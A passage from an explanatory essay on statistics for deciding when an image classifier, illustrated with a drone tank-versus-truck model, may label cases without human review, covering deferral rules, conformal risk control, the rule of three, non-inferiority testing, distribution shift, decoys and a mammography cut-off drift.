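Under Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer, images that the model is likely to get wrong go to a person. But if smoke covers most of a vehicle, the analyst may be just as likely to get it wrong. By the break-even formula, a review is worthwhile only if the analyst's chance of error on that image is lower than the model's by more than the review cost divided by the error cost. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 200, the difference must be more than 0.5 percentage points. If the model is wrong about smoky images 40% of the time and analysts are wrong 39.8% of the time, the difference is only 0.2 points, so it would be better to send another drone than to ask an analyst.

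Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. Developers jointly train one function that labels the case and another that decides whether to pass it to an expert. Singh and colleagues describe how the training accounts for the experts' accuracy and what their time costs. The model can then concentrate on images that people find difficult and pass on those they find easy, even if it is fairly confident about them. Muric and Minton describe extensions of the method to teams, where the system also chooses which expert gets the case. They also cite a proof that finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear models, so practical systems use approximations.

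The method requires records of the reviewers' decisions on many images, along with the correct answer for each. Those records go out of date when the reviewers change. A team without them can use the two cut-offs instead, which need only calibrated scores and an estimate of the costs. Muric and Minton note that the simpler approach of relying on a network's own confidence has proved quite effective.

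### A cap with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a cut-off so that a chosen kind of mistake stays below a cap on average, without assuming that the scores are calibrated or follow bell curves. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it. For the tank model, it would work like this:

1. Choose the mistake to limit and the cap. Here the mistake is clearing a tank as a truck, and the cap is 0.1% of all images, or 10 a day.
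2. Collect images from the same drones that the model has not seen in training, and have people label them correctly. Suppose there are 9,999.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the tanks in this sample that score below it.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,000, the size of the sample plus one.
5. Use the highest cut-off for which the result is no more than 0.1%.

In symbols, if *k* of the *n* sample images are tanks below the cut-off and α is the cap, the condition is

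$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With these numbers *k* can be at most 9, so the cut-off goes at the score of the tenth-lowest tank.

The extra 1 stands for the next image, whose true class nobody knows yet. The method assumes the worst case and counts it as a mistake. If the new image comes from the same source as the 9,999 others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 10,000. At most 10 of those are mistakes, so its chance of being a mistake is at most 0.1%.

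The guarantee holds for a bad model as well as a good one, but a bad model can decide far fewer images alone. With this cap, the 90% model would decide about 6,600 images a day, and the 60% model from the previous section about 590.

*CRC-Router* (2026) applies the method to medical AI, deciding separately for each finding whether to accept it or pass it to a clinician. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) uses the same family of methods for security alerts, where software either names the attacker's technique or leaves the alert to an analyst. In both, the cap applies to the share of all cases that the software decides alone and gets wrong.

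A cap on errors as a share of all images can still allow a high error rate among the images the model accepts. Suppose a model accepts only 100 of the 10,000 images and gets 10 of them wrong. It meets the cap of 0.1% of all images, yet one in ten of the labels that take effect without review is wrong. The security paper warns of this and reports the error rate among automated decisions only as a diagnostic.

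Bai and Jin offer both kinds of guarantee and explain when each is suitable. A cap on the total suits someone who can accept only a fixed amount of harm, such as a commander who can tolerate ten missed tanks a day however many images the model clears. A cap on the error among accepted cases suits someone who wants to rely on each automatic label, such as a pilot who sees only the label "tank".

The second guarantee is harder to provide. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes this to the error rate's denominator, the number of accepted cases, which varies with the data. Lowering the tank model's cut-off can only reduce the number of tanks it clears, and the original method relies on this. But a stricter cut-off can raise the error rate among accepted cases by removing a larger share of the correct labels than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos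 and colleagues showed that their original method can fail by an arbitrary amount when a stricter setting can increase the loss.

Angelopoulos (2026) addresses this problem in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. If removing any one image from the sample would barely change the results, the guarantee still holds after a small correction, which one can estimate by redrawing the sample many times. Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, using 1,000 labelled images to set a cut-off that aimed for 90% accuracy among accepted images. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly over 90% with it. The estimated correction worked well in these tests, but Angelopoulos leaves proving its reliability to future work.

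### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over both the new case and the labelled sample used to set the cut-off (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An unlucky sample can therefore produce a cut-off that stays too permissive until someone replaces it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this variation on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each polyp's area on average. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times, each time with a different random sample of 1,000 images. The average share missed was 9.87%, within the target, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the repetitions missed more than 10%. People who need their own cut-off to be safe can use a stricter method, Learn then Test, which limits the chance of choosing a cut-off that misses the target. In Angelopoulos's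 ImageNet test, that method met the target comfortably but accepted fewer images.

A low average error rate can also hide a group of images that the model often gets wrong. The tank model's error rate is only 0.11% on the images it decides alone with the two cost-based cut-offs. But only nine or ten of those images show tanks, and it gets seven of them wrong.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem with conformal prediction, the older method from which conformal risk control grew. It gives each case a set of possible labels, which might contain "tank", "truck", both or neither. The model can act alone when the set has exactly one label and hand the rest to a person. The usual guarantee is that the set contains the right label in, say, 90% of cases overall. In tests on 15 datasets, including card fraud and mammography, the sets sometimes met the overall target while containing the right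 label for fewer than 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate limit for each class fixed this, raising the share of rare cases whose sets contained the right label by an average of 61.7 percentage points. The data were tables of measurements, not photographs, but the problem has the same cause in both, because common cases dominate the average.

Ndaoud and colleagues point out that even a separate guarantee for each class doesn't ensure that single labels are accurate. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 images get both labels, so their sets always contain the right one. The other 2,000 get one automatic label each, and half of those labels are wrong. The sets still contain the right answer 90% of the time.

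A limit for each class also doesn't protect groups within that class. If the tank model is allowed to miss ten tanks a day, it could miss every snow-covered tank and still stay within the limit. Developers can set a separate limit for snow-covered tanks, but only if they think of it beforehand and have enough labelled pictures of them.

The guarantee also covers only the step that the sample tested. Sikar and colleagues warn that a safe classifier doesn't make the whole system safe. For example, the cap of ten missed tanks a day doesn't count tanks the detector never found.

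All these guarantees require future images to resemble past ones. More precisely, the old and new images must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This condition fails if the drones move from desert to forest, or if tanks become more common. If the share of images containing tanks doubled, the lower cost-based cut-off would let through about 14 tanks a day instead of 7, even with the same model.

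Bai and Jin extend their method to cases where the mix of images changes but the link between an image and its correct label stays the same. The extended method gives more weight to the old images that look most like the new ones. This can help with a move to terrain that already appears in the sample, but not with a tank that looks like nothing in the sample. An enemy who discovers which disguises the model clears as trucks also has good reason to use them more often.

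## How much testing shows that mistakes are rare enough?

The caps and costs in the last section apply to a model's true error rate, which a test can only estimate. If a model mistakes 1 truck in 1,000 for a tank on average, a test on 1,000 trucks has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes and a 26% chance of finding two or more. Two developers could test the same model and honestly report error rates of zero and 0.2%.

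### The rule of three

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on *n* trucks. If its true error rate is *p* and the trucks are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate that is still plausible is usually taken to be the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

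If a model makes no errors in *n* trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would get a clean result by luck less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever a series of operations has no reported complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

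To show that a model mistakes fewer than 1 truck in 1,000 for a tank, a tester must test it on about 3,000 trucks and see no errors. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) derives this rule from a general formula that also covers tests with errors. The table uses that formula and also gives the chance that two good models would pass.

| Errors allowed | Trucks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
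|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| **1** | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| **2** | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

A model with half the allowed error rate will probably fail all three tests. To pass, developers need either a much larger test or a model with an error rate far below the limit.

The tester also has to choose a row in advance. Someone who plans to test 3,000 trucks, finds an error, and extends the test to 4,700 and then perhaps 6,300 gives the model extra chances to pass. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

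The same rule works for missed tanks. To show a sensitivity of 99%, the model has to find all of about 300 tanks. If one in every 20 images contains a tank, a tester has to label about 6,000 images to collect that many, which takes 50 hours at 30 seconds per image. Letting the model pick out likely tanks for the test would save time, but it would leave out the tanks the model misses.

The limit of 3/*n* is a pessimistic figure. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best guess. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures has none in 50 patients. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a sign of improvement, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%. But if the hospital's risk were still 1%, it would have a 60% chance of having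 no such deaths in 50 patients. The upper limit is the safer guide when deciding whether to stop checking a model's work.

### Rare labels need the most testing

When a class is rare, precision can depend on false-positive rates too small for most tests to measure. *The First Positive* gives the example of a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000, where raising the false-positive rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 cuts precision from 100% to 4.9%.

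With the cost-based cut-offs, the model labels only two or three images a day "tank" without review. Even if it gives none of 3,000 test trucks that label, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.1%, or nine or ten of the 9,500 trucks that pass each day. About four in five of the automatic "tank" labels could therefore be wrong despite a perfect test result. To show directly that 99.9% of those labels are right, the tester would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors, and the drones would take more than three years to produce that many.

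### When a test is worth less than its size

All these numbers assume independent images. If 3,000 pictures of trucks come from 60 videos, with one truck filmed in 50 frames each time, the model may get all 50 frames right or all 50 wrong. The test then contains 60 trucks, and a clean result shows only that the error rate is below 5%. Usually the frames differ somewhat. If videos have *m* frames each and mistakes within a video have a correlation of ρ, the images are worth about

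$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 frames are worth 278, and the limit is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Lonkar warns of the same problem with several pages from one bank statement, or several invoices on one supplier's template.

A test can also give the wrong result because its reference labels are wrong. If people have mislabelled 1 in 200 of the test trucks, a perfect model will appear to make 15 mistakes in 3,000 and fail. If the people who label the test images see the model's answer first, they may copy its errors, and a bad model will pass. Lonkar recommends that two people label each critical item independently and record it as ambiguous when the evidence doesn't settle it. Two labels may still not be enough when analysts are right only 84% of the time, as in the Maven data. A tester then needs better evidence than the model had, such as a closer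 photograph or a visit to the site.

Developers can also overestimate a model's accuracy by choosing its settings on the test data. Suppose they try 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 trucks, so if the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version made none. Versions tested on the same images tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers that chance but keeps it above 5%. Lonkar recommends choosing the cut-off on one set of cases, testing it once on another, and not relaxing it after seeing the errors.

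Adjusting one cut-off on one score is less harmful. If a tester places it just above the highest-scoring of 3,000 trucks, the limit of 3/*n* still holds, by a counting argument similar to the one behind conformal risk control. But the observed error rate of zero is then uninformative, because the tester chose the cut-off to produce it.

A large test may also contain very few cases of the kind that matters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups such as age groups. If 15 of the 300 test tanks are under snow and the model finds them all, it could still be missing up to 18% of snow-covered tanks. To show 99% sensitivity in each of ten conditions, the tester needs 3,000 tanks. Each result still has a 5% chance of being a fluke. To keep the chance of any fluke below 5%, the tester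 needs about 530 tanks per condition, or 106,000 images per condition at the usual base rate. These figures apply only if the test images resemble the ones the model will process in use, which the next section covers.

### Thirty-three images without a mistake

In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect, such as scratches and pits. They trained four networks on 1,259 images, used 270 more to choose among them, and kept another 270 for testing. The best network labelled 268 of the test images correctly, or 99.3%.

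Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya then tested a rule for letting the network act alone. An image went to a person if the network's confidence was below 0.90, or if its confidence in the two most likely classes differed by less than 0.10. They fixed both thresholds before the test. The rule sent 237 images to review, including the two that the network had mislabelled, and accepted 33, all correctly labelled.

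An accuracy of 100% on 33 images is weak evidence, because it is still compatible with an error rate of 8.7% among accepted cases. The paper reports a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider and allows 10.6%. The network made two errors on the full set of 270 images, which puts its overall error rate below about 2.3%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the network as a whole than for the images it would decide alone. The accepted images are probably easier, but the test is too small to show how much easier. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 at this coverage of 12% would require about 24,500 test images, and the whole dataset has 1,799.

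The network was also more accurate than its confidence implied. It correctly labelled all 223 images for which its confidence was between 0.60 and 0.90, although its average confidence in them was only 80%. A cut-off of 0.60 would have accepted 256 images without an error and put the limit at about 1.2%. Only these results suggest that 0.60 works, which is a good reason to test it on new images. The images were also clean. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, accuracy on all 270 images fell to 88%, and with stronger distortions it fell below 40%.

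### Showing that a model is no worse than a person

No test can show that a model and an analyst have exactly the same error rate. A test may find no significant difference only because it is too small. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya describe their two best networks, which labelled 268 and 267 images correctly, as statistically comparable. But with so few images, the networks' true error rates could still differ by about two percentage points.

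A non-inferiority test starts with a margin, the largest shortfall that people will accept. The model passes if the results rule out a larger shortfall. For an image classifier, the break-even formula in the last section can give the margin. If an error costs as much as 200 reviews, for example, the margin is half a percentage point.

For a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance that a deserving model passes, the number of images that the model and the analysts each need to label is roughly

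$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\left[e_M(1-e_M)+e_H(1-e_H)\right]}{\left(\delta-(e_M-e_H)\right)^2}$$

where *e*<sub>M</sub> and *e*<sub>H</sub> are the expected error rates of the model and the analysts, and δ is the margin. If both are wrong 2% of the time and the margin is half a point, *n* is about 9,700. With a margin of a tenth of a point, it is about 242,000. A better model makes the job easier. If it is wrong 1.5% of the time, about 2,100 images are enough to show that it is no more than half a point worse than the analysts, while showing that it is actually better takes about 8,500.

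Drug researchers use comparison groups when they can't expect to see zero cases of harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups and a non-inferiority limit.

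This method can pass a model that is worse than the analysts if the margin is generous. Small losses can also add up if developers compare each new version only with the previous one. With a margin of half a percentage point, four updates could raise the error rate from 2% to 4% while every version passes. Developers should therefore compare every version with the analysts.

### Failures too rare to test for

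Some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible test could confirm that they are. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli consider software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

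Driving raises the same difficulty. In the United States, crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the think tank RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. To have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% lower, they would need 11 billion miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night about 500 years. Injuries are much more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% lower injury rate.

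Testing an image classifier on stored pictures is much faster than test-driving a car, but someone still has to label the pictures correctly. Suppose a commander will accept one truck a year being mistaken for a tank. About 3.5 million trucks pass in a year, so the classifier must get through 10.4 million trucks in the test without an error. The computing would take about a week at the speed of the steel-defect network on a laptop. Labelling the pictures would take one analyst 47 years at 30 seconds each.

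Requiring two or three models to agree is not a reliable way around this, because they may make the same mistakes. If each makes one mistake in 1,000, two will be wrong together once in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated, and Butler and Finelli explain why testers can't assume they are. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Image models can share mistakes too, as when the two different networks in the first section both mistook a fire truck for a military vehicle.

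Butler and Finelli's conclusion does not apply to every system. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore worries that engineers who never try to measure it will miss chances to reduce risk. For moderate targets such as 1 error in 1,000, testing is practical.

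Stricter targets require evidence beyond testing. A NASA page that Butler curated recommends formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* adds that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system for them from the start. A proof could establish that a weapon never fires on a score below the cut-off, but not that the vehicle is a tank, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in a photograph.

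Earlier results can shorten a test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine a test result of no mistakes with what they already know. If tests of a closely related model justify counting that knowledge as 1,000 trucks without a mistake, the new test needs about 2,000 more instead of 3,000. But a developer who wants to pass will be tempted to give old evidence too much weight, and retraining can change which images a model gets wrong.

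Kalra and Paddock suggest simulations, tests in selected difficult situations, and pilot projects, with rules that regulators revise as results come in. They still expect some uncertainty to remain. For the tank model, the most practical pilot is to keep the reviewers for a while and compare their labels with the model's. Each day of full review adds 9,500 trucks and 500 tanks to the test with little extra work, as long as the reviewers decide before they see the model's answer.

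### Do average scores hide what people are good at?

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a post from about 2022 on the forum LessWrong, argues that machine-learning tests measure average performance, while jobs like driving require the worst-case reliability that people show. The best models read about 99.9% of handwritten digits correctly in a standard test. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, which is one fatal mistake per 10 billion decisions at the post's assumed rate of 100 decisions per mile.

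The post is right that ordinary tests can't detect rare failures. The digit test has 10,000 images, so even a perfect score would only show an error rate below 3 in 10,000. But the comparison with drivers is unfair, because it compares all of a model's mistakes with only the human mistakes that kill someone. Several commenters point out that drivers make many errors and quickly correct most of them, on roads designed to limit the harm from mistakes. If drivers got one decision in 1,000 wrong and one error in ten million was fatal, they would make a fatal error in one decision in 10 billion, the same rate used in the comparison. That fatality rate is also an average over sober and drunk drivers.

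People aren't nearly that reliable at recognising things in pictures, as the Maven analysts' 84% shows. One commenter suggests that people are good at acting cautiously, for example by slowing down when they see something odd on the road. A model that hands uncertain images to a person does something similar. The same commenter guesses that digit-reading models could reach one error in a million, or even ten million, by declining the most confusing 0.2% of digits. That may be true, but to confirm a rate of one in ten million, someone would have to check 30 million accepted digits and find no mistakes.

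Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), so the post's main example, which describes driverless cars as stuck in testing, is out of date. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies roughly 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans*, 2026).

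An independent study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The average may not hold in every city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. These figures also cover crashes and injuries, not deaths. Showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 40 times the distance Waymo has driven.

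Waymo's record suggests that an imperfect recognition model can be part of a system that is safer than people. A car can take another image a fraction of a second later, and it can brake while the classification is uncertain. If a missile is fired on the tank model's first label, there is no chance to correct a mistake. Requiring the model to label the same vehicle "tank" in five pictures from different angles would help, but only to the extent that its mistakes across those pictures are unrelated. A truck towing a long green load may look military from every side.

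## Why does accuracy fall in the field, and how quickly would anyone notice?

A test result holds only for images like those in the test. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to test a model and those it is later used on. Conditions such as terrain, weather or camera angle may change. Tanks may become rarer or more common. The model may have relied on something that just happened to appear with tanks in the training pictures, such as a bright sky. An enemy may disguise tanks or set out fakes. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies, and some are much harder to notice than others.

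### New conditions

In late 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force explained why the experimental targeting model mentioned earlier was about 25% accurate but 90% confident. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, picked up by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reports that the model did well at detecting a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. Its accuracy fell sharply when it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson blamed the training data.

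A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of being right. The model was right 25% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 3, so the odds implied by its confidence were 27 times too high. Calibrating the scores beforehand wouldn't have prevented this, because the developers would have used images from the old angle. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the test how much of the fall in accuracy came from the angle alone.

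*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) isolated the effect of the radar's viewing angle using images of 40 civilian vehicle models. The radar pointed 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees below the horizontal. Networks trained at a single angle correctly identified 83% to 89% of new images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Training at two or three angles didn't help when the total number of training images stayed the same.

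Collections of reference images also have gaps, and Shaya found that a partly complete collection can be worse than a uniformly poor one. One network trained on images of all 40 vehicle models at 15 degrees, but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees it recognised 69% of the images of those 30 models, but only 9% of the images of the other ten. It labelled almost 90% of the ten models' images as one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep angle with them. When none of the models had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22%. If an army has many overhead pictures of civilian trucks but few of a new enemy tank, its network could likewise label the tank a truck.

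This failure is fairly easy to guard against. The software has the angle of every radar image, so Shaya suggests that it compare that angle with those of the reference images for each possible answer and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. There is no such measurement for snow, smoke or unfamiliar buildings. Maven's accuracy fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines because the scenery changed, which no sensor setting would have shown.

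### Fewer tanks, same model

Suppose the cameras, the weather and the vehicles stay the same, but most of the tanks leave. The drones now photograph 100 tanks and 9,900 trucks a day. The model still finds 90% of the tanks, which is 90, and still mistakes 10% of the trucks for tanks, which is 990. Its precision has fallen from 32% to about 8%. If *b* is the share of images that show tanks,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}$$

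Accuracy gives no warning, because the model still labels 90% of all images correctly.

Each score also now means a lower chance of a tank. A score of 3.29 used to mean a 90% chance and now means 63%. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct this without retraining the model, by multiplying the odds for each image by the new ratio of tanks to trucks and dividing by the old one. Here that means multiplying by about 0.19. With corrected odds and the same weighting of errors as before, the model can clear about 8,350 images a day as trucks and miss six tanks. With the old cut-off it would clear about 6,300 and miss one or two. A fall in the base rate makes "tank" labels less trustworthy and "truck" labels more so. A rise does the opposite, which is more dangerous for a convoy that relies on the "truck" labels.

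The change immediately reduces the number of flags from 1,400 a day to 1,080. But the number would fall by the same amount if there were still 500 tanks and the model now found only 26% of them, perhaps because of snow. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look at images the model did not flag.

### The network that learned the weather

For decades, lecturers have told students the story of an army neural network trained to find tanks hidden among trees. It labelled every test photograph correctly and then failed on a new set. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

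Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions of the story and concluded that it probably never happened. None of them leads back to an original report. The citations go back only to around 1992, to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who at first called the story a legend and then, in a book the same year, dropped that word. The versions also disagree on almost everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, whether the tanks were photographed on sunny or cloudy days, and whether the clue was the weather or, as in one version, a difference in how the laboratory developed two rolls of film.

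Branwen traces the story to a question at a conference in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, heard a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin recalled this in 2013 but didn't mention anyone checking. Branwen thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose method reduced photographs to outlines and so probably discarded overall brightness. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports, which may be why nobody published a rebuttal.

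Branwen also doubts that a modern network would make this mistake, because developers usually start with a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a huge, varied collection of pictures, and they brighten and darken the training images at random. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, writing for the company Aligned AI, tested this with a CLIP model, the type of network that Alblas and colleagues ran on vehicles in Ukraine. They fine-tuned it on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it separated these perfectly. They then ran it on pictures in which brightness and tanks went together less often. In the model's ranking of a random 30 of these, the end that should have held the tanks had more pictures without a tank than with one.

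The experiment shows that prior training on varied pictures doesn't rule out the mistake. It is weak evidence of how often developers make the mistake by accident, since Leask and colleagues built the bias into the data on purpose. Branwen quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, on an accidental case. Dietterich's students photographed insects in alcohol, one species at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier learned to identify species by the bubbles. It scored surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that it was ignoring the insects.

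Shaya's radar tests suggest that such problems may be worse, at least for vehicles, than Branwen argues when he calls them real but neither very common nor very serious in practice. MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been a standard test for more than 25 years, and good networks score about 99% on it. Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge, and trained a network on what remained. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer set of 40 civilian models, a network got 63% right with the vehicle removed.

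Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, had already traced part of the effect in MSTAR to the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, which was similar across the images. When they varied that ratio at random, networks relied less on the background, but large ones still used it.

Shaya then tested the effect of changing the background. A network trained on photographs of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil was 97% accurate on further images from those places, but only 23% accurate on images taken among factories, city streets and woods. Blacking out most of the background in training and testing raised the 23% to 31%, so the background had been misleading the network. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Most of the loss must have had other causes, and removing every misleading background would still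 have left the network inaccurate in the new settings.

A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one first trained on ordinary photographs, although the two had almost the same accuracy on the standard tests. Shaya therefore recommends that researchers publish two extra results with every accuracy figure, one with the vehicle removed and one with only the vehicle visible. Each requires one more training run.

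### An opponent who adapts

Unlike bad weather, an enemy can look for a model's weak points. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that the aim was to confuse image-matching software, and said many vision models had trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) also reports that Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac.

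More recent reports describe the same contest on the ground. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that Russia has painted military vehicles in bold patterns, like the dazzle camouflage on First World War ships, that may hide the vehicles from Ukrainian drones. Katsaros (2026) reports in the Greek article *Ρωσία* that Russia is buying inflatable models of tanks and fighter aircraft from China. UNN's Ukrainian news report *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) describes fake firing positions with mannequins, intended to distract drones that use machine vision.

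Disguises cause the model to miss tanks, while decoys cause false alarms. Suppose 2% of the tanks in a test have a certain paint pattern and the model misses 90% of those. This lowers its sensitivity by less than two percentage points. In a test with 300 tanks, that is five or six misses, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. If the enemy then paints every tank that way, the model misses 450 of the day's 500 tanks. If the enemy instead sets out 500 inflatable tanks and the model flags 90% of them, as it would real ones, it produces 450 more false alarms a day. Analysts looking at the same images may be fooled as well.

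The experts Chapple consulted think that any vivid pattern will soon stop working, presumably because developers can add it to the training pictures. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned that an opponent would quickly discount a simple inflatable F-35, so a decoy also has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily routine. But the side using the disguise can usually act first. Moore complained that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something other than tyres on the wings the next day and break the model again. Moore wanted people using the models in the field to be able to label new pictures and start retraining the models themselves.

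For these reasons, a past error rate is a much weaker guide to future errors when an enemy adapts than when the weather changes. Tests in autumn and winter can give a fair idea of how the model will do next winter, but a test on last year's tanks can't give the error rate on a disguise that someone will design after studying the model's mistakes.

### When only the cut-off is wrong

Sometimes a model still ranks cases well in new conditions, and only its cut-off needs to change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found this with Google's mammography model, which scores a woman's breast X-rays and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score is above the cut-off. On about 116,000 stored cases, mostly from 2015 and 2016, the model found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first of the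 two people who normally read each set of images. Both figures look low because the count included cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.

The team then ran the model on new patients at two London screening services from late 2023, with cut-offs based on 2016 data. At one service the model flagged 11.3% of women for recall, while first readers recalled 3.8%. At the other, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%. Among the 3,678 women in this period, the model flagged about 260 more than the first readers did. Yet it separated breasts with cancer from healthy ones as well as it had on the old images. In both sets of images, a randomly chosen breast with cancer had about a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

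After about two weeks the team raised the cut-offs, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. The target was at most two percentage points above the first readers' rate, which was by then 4.7% at both services, so the first service just met the target and the second was still more than three points over it.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer X-ray machines, a different mix of women, and first readers who had become more selective. The machines probably mattered a good deal, because in the stored cases the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the same maker's older one.

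The London team noticed quickly because the error made the model flag too many people. An error in the other direction is easier to overlook. If a new camera raised every score in the tank example by 0.5, false alarms at the cut-off of 1.28 would more than double, from 950 to about 2,070, and the analysts would complain the same day. If the camera lowered every score by 0.5, analysts using the cost-based cut-offs would review only 2,300 images instead of 3,900. They would have less reason to complain, even though the model would miss 22 tanks a day instead of 7.

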